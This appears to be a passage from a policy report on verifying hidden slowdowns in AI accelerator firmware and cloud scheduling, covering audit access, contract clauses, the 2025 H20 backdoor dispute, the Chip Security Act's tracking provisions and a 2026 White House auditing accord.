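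The provider and the inspector also have to trust the added devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and checking randomly chosen chips against it. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result. Cankaya doesn't think rival governments will ever agree to trust the same complex chip, so each side uses its own and compares the results. The only parts that both must inspect are simple optical ones such as fibre splitters, which contain no logic. A customer and a cloud provider may not need separate chips if both trust the same auditor.

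An interlock could itself be used to slow a job. All the accelerator's data passes through it, and Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to block work that breaks the rules, so altered software on the interlock could delay one customer's data. To prevent this, they would require several parties to approve each update. A fibre splitter can't delay traffic because it only copies light, but Cankaya's design also passes the traffic through the filter that removes hidden signals, and that filter could delay it.

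## Who has the access and authority to check

Most of the checks described so far need someone else's permission. Network taps have to be installed inside the provider's building, and a source review needs the vendor's files. Even a customer that only times its own jobs may have a contract that restricts what it can publish. The chance that a hidden slowdown is exposed therefore depends partly on who is looking and what they would gain or lose by finding it.

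### Vendors and providers

NVIDIA is best placed to establish what its firmware does, and it can publish as much of the code as it likes. But customers who suspect NVIDIA have little reason to accept its word, and NVIDIA can't tell how a particular cloud provider schedules jobs unless the provider shares its records.

A cloud provider has those records, along with readings from every chip in its fleet. Its incentives depend on who is slowing the jobs. If NVIDIA's firmware held back some jobs, the provider would have paid for performance it never received, and it could compare thousands of chips to find out. It might still complain only in private, because it needs NVIDIA's next shipment. If the provider's own scheduler caused the slowdown, the people who set it up would also have the best evidence. Publishing the scheduler's logs could also reveal other customers' business.

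Google designs its TPUs, runs the cloud that rents them out, and competes with some of the AI developers that rent them. No separate cloud provider exists that could notice a slowdown caused by the firmware and have its own reasons to object.

### Large and small customers

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent. A developer that rents 10,000 of them for a year pays about $175 million, and a hidden 5% slowdown wastes nearly $9 million of that. Paying several engineers to run paired tests all year would cost less. A start-up with eight GPUs pays about $140,000, and the same slowdown costs it about $7,000, which wouldn't pay for much of an investigation.

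Large customers have more chips to compare and more bargaining power than small ones. They can ask for the provider's logs, a minimum speed or a security review of the firmware. But they may not want to publish what they find, because timings of their training runs could help competitors, and a quiet refund may be worth more than a public dispute with a supplier they can't easily replace. Small customers have less reason to keep their results private, but a week of slow performance at one start-up is weak evidence. They would have to pool their results, as Geekbench's users did with their iPhone scores.

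### Auditors and governments

A hired auditor needs its client's permission to see material and to publish findings. In the OCP SAFE scheme, for example, the vendor decides whether to publish the short-form report. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must examine and who receives their opinion. No such law seems to exist for accelerator firmware. A group of customers could hire their own auditor, who would have less reason to favour NVIDIA but no right to see the company's source code.

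A government could create that right, or bargain for access. Huawei let British reviewers read its source code because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and a country that buys many accelerators could try to strike a similar bargain. A government could also order a cloud provider to hand over its scheduling rules. But the government may keep its findings secret for security reasons, and it may want a throttle for its own purposes, such as the one Ma and Forzani propose.

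The table gives what each party could establish about an H100 in a cloud, assuming that nobody has forged the attestation evidence.

| Checker | Is the code the vendor's own? | What does the code do? | Did the job get its due? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip vendor | Yes | Yes, from the source | Not without the provider's records |
| Cloud provider | Yes, relying on NVIDIA's reference values | Only what tests reveal | Yes for its own scheduling and power limits, but not for a rule hidden in firmware |
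| Large customer | Yes, where the service offers attestation | Only what tests reveal, unless its contract gives it more | Often, from repeated timings and long records |
| Small customer | Yes, where the service offers attestation | Very little | Only if the slowdown is large or steady |
| Hired auditor | Yes, with access to the machine | Yes, if the vendor supplies complete source and a matching build | Yes, if the provider opens its logs and the firmware has passed review |
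| Government | Yes, with access to the machine | Yes, if it can obtain the source and employ people to read it | Yes, if it can compel the provider to open its logs and has had the firmware reviewed |

### Uptime and speed in cloud contracts

Standard cloud contracts have mostly promised uptime rather than speed. Amazon's agreement for its rented servers, for example, has for years treated a server as unavailable when it loses its connection to the outside world, so a slow server still counts as available. Amazon has compensated customers for unavailability with credits against later bills.

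A guarantee of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a job runs at 90% of its normal speed all month, it loses the equivalent of 72 hours, a hundred times as much, but the slowdown doesn't violate the uptime guarantee.

Large customers often negotiate their own terms and keep them confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many contracts include a minimum speed. A useful clause would have to allow for normal differences between chips, because some healthy A100s would fail if it set a single speed for all of them. A better clause would time part of the customer's own job ten times on each chip when the contract starts, then repeat the test later. The chip's attested identity would confirm that both tests ran on the same chip.

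If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.1%, as on AMD's MI60, the difference between two averages of ten independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5%. A provider whose contract required it to stay within 3% of the first average would therefore almost never breach it by chance. This requirement would not catch a slowdown already present during the first test. The contract could also forbid the provider from ranking jobs by owner and let an auditor read the scheduler's rules.

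### Clauses that restrict benchmarks

A customer who finds a slowdown may not be free to publish the finding. In the 1980s, Oracle began forbidding its customers to publish benchmarks of its database without permission, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering ones. Other software companies copied the restriction, known as a DeWitt clause. A chip vendor could put one in the licence for its closed software.

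Amazon's cloud terms have been more permissive in recent years, letting customers publish benchmarks that include everything needed to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may publish benchmarks of the customer's products.

That condition is reasonable for an ordinary speed test, but it's awkward for someone looking for a selective slowdown. A customer who published every detail of a disguised job would show the provider and the vendor how to recognise it. The customer could finish the tests before publishing and use a different disguise next time. A job that contains a secret model is a bigger problem, because the customer can't publish the model at all.

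An outright ban on disclosing results would do more harm with accelerators than it does with databases. Anyone with a copy of a database can repeat a benchmark, but a slowdown aimed at one customer may not appear when somebody else runs the same job. Several affected customers would have to compare results, which the ban might prevent. An auditor could instead collect their results in confidence, if the contracts let customers share them with an adviser.

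### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA and publicly demanded answers about the H20, a Hopper chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked the chip's sale in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

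A longer denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

Neither side appears to have published any technical evidence. The regulator didn't name its experts, or point to a command or a part of the chip. NVIDIA wrote that good security requires "independent validation", but didn't release an audit, source code or test results with its denial.

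The regulator's claim and NVIDIA's denial could both be true. The claim was about technology NVIDIA had developed, while the denial was about what its chips contain. NVIDIA could have known how to disable a chip remotely without building that function into the H20.

An outsider who found a shutdown command could have settled the matter by publishing it, because anyone with an H20 could then have tried it. Showing that no such command exists is much harder. The regulator could obtain H20s and have skilled people read the GSP firmware, but the code that accepts the command might be in one of the security processors or in the circuits. Testers also could not trigger the command by guessing if it needed NVIDIA's signature.

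Clearing NVIDIA convincingly would have required a review like the one Britain conducted of Huawei, with the complete source code and a matching binary, and probably some inspection of the silicon. No such review seems to have taken place. It is also hard to think of a laboratory that NVIDIA, Washington and Beijing would all have trusted with the source code.

Chinese buyers could still have protected themselves without settling the question. An operator that kept its H20s on an isolated network could block remote commands from reaching the chips and tracking reports from leaving them. But it would still have to install NVIDIA's drivers and firmware, and a timer set to disable the chip on a certain date would work without any outside message.

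NVIDIA's denial that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware doesn't cover silent deprioritisation. A rule could slow large training runs without being any of these, just as NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter slowed cryptocurrency mining.

### The Chip Security Act

According to Tang, the Chinese regulator also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced a bill for this purpose in May 2025. As first written, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have made the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days.

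That text also ordered the department to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how an illegally obtained chip works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the bill, took the second item to mean either reduced performance or a kill switch. If the department found any such method appropriate, it would have had to require its use within two more years. The bill could therefore have led to chips that recognise a workload and slow it down with the government's approval.

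Lawmakers have since removed both studies. Huizenga offered a later version in June as an addition to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must check | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
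| Methods that the text lists | None | Site audits, company attestations, location pings, or others |
| Studies of workloads and altered function | Required | Not mentioned |
| Stronger mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |
| Kill switches | No limit | Nothing in the section directs the department to require them |

The Commerce Department could choose different methods of checking for different regions and companies. In a site audit, someone visits the data centre and counts the chips. In an attestation, a company formally states that it still controls all its chips; the term here does not mean a cryptographic report from a GPU. In a location ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and each extra millisecond means it could be up to 150 km farther away.

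The chip's key signs the reply to a ping, so someone who extracted the key could leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer for a chip in another country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March text calls site audits "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random, so an operator might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The June text has the same wording. Predictable timing probes similarly give an operator time to prepare.

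The bill would let the department record the location and user of every exported AI chip and require designers, sellers and operators to supply the information for that record. That information can include essential information about the tracking mechanism, but not about the rest of the firmware or how fast a customer's job runs. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would take ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. Ten people might manage the licences and reports, but reviewing code could take more. The centre that reviewed Huawei's code had 38 staff for one company's products.

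### Is the tracking itself safe?

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether a tracking mechanism would create the kind of hidden control the Chinese regulator alleged. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that it wouldn't, because the software would be transparent, under the owner's control, and unable to read workloads or change performance. According to the paper, a software update could add location pings to existing chips, and companies would keep the data unless they had a problem to report. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and expects location checks to let American companies sell more chips to trusted countries.

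The Action Fund also writes that the bill forbids kill switches, which overstates the limit. The June text says the section can't be read as an order to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. It doesn't stop vendors from adding them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The promise of transparent software isn't in the text either, because the text doesn't require anyone to publish the code.

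The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued in response to the 2025 text that attackers could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to locate or disable chips in hospitals, armies and power grids, and that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. It also expected extra components and power use to slow the chips. That objection is weak for a location ping, which needs no new hardware and takes a few milliseconds. The worry about flaws is more serious, because the mechanism would add code that responds to outside messages, and Supermicro's controllers show how hard it can be to get such code right.

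The industry's doubts about feasibility look weaker than they did. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster recalls that NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Alpay and Alpay also located a rented B200, which suggests that the basic method works.

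Unless NVIDIA published the tracking code's source with a reproducible build, buyers would have to trust NVIDIA and the American government about what the code does, which is unlikely to satisfy the Chinese regulator.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the act on 26 March. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July Beijing denounced the plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December.

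*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, with new requirements for companies to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill that week, but it was not yet law, and its wording on tracking may differ from the June version. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences could affect who may rent a GPU, but they wouldn't guarantee the renter any particular speed.

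Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans to propose a licence for operating advanced GPUs, with a system that would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A mechanism that can stop an unlicensed chip from starting is much closer to a kill switch than a location ping is, so buyers would have more reason to want its code audited.

### The auditors in the White House accord

NVIDIA has agreed to hire an outside auditor, but apparently not to audit its firmware. In September 2026, NVIDIA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the accord covers internal controls and board oversight.

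The companies later agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

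None of these commitments mentions firmware, chips or the way a cloud divides its machines among customers. They don't define what the auditor must examine, and the only kind of safety they name is model safety. NVIDIA also develops AI models, so its auditor could satisfy the commitments by examining those models without examining the GSP firmware. The commitments also don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

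NVIDIA could widen its auditor's job. Its standards for technical controls aren't due until the end of January, and could cover the code that sets clock speeds and schedules work. Google could do the same for its TPUs and its cloud. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds, are not among the six, so even a broad reading of the accord wouldn't have an auditor check their schedulers.
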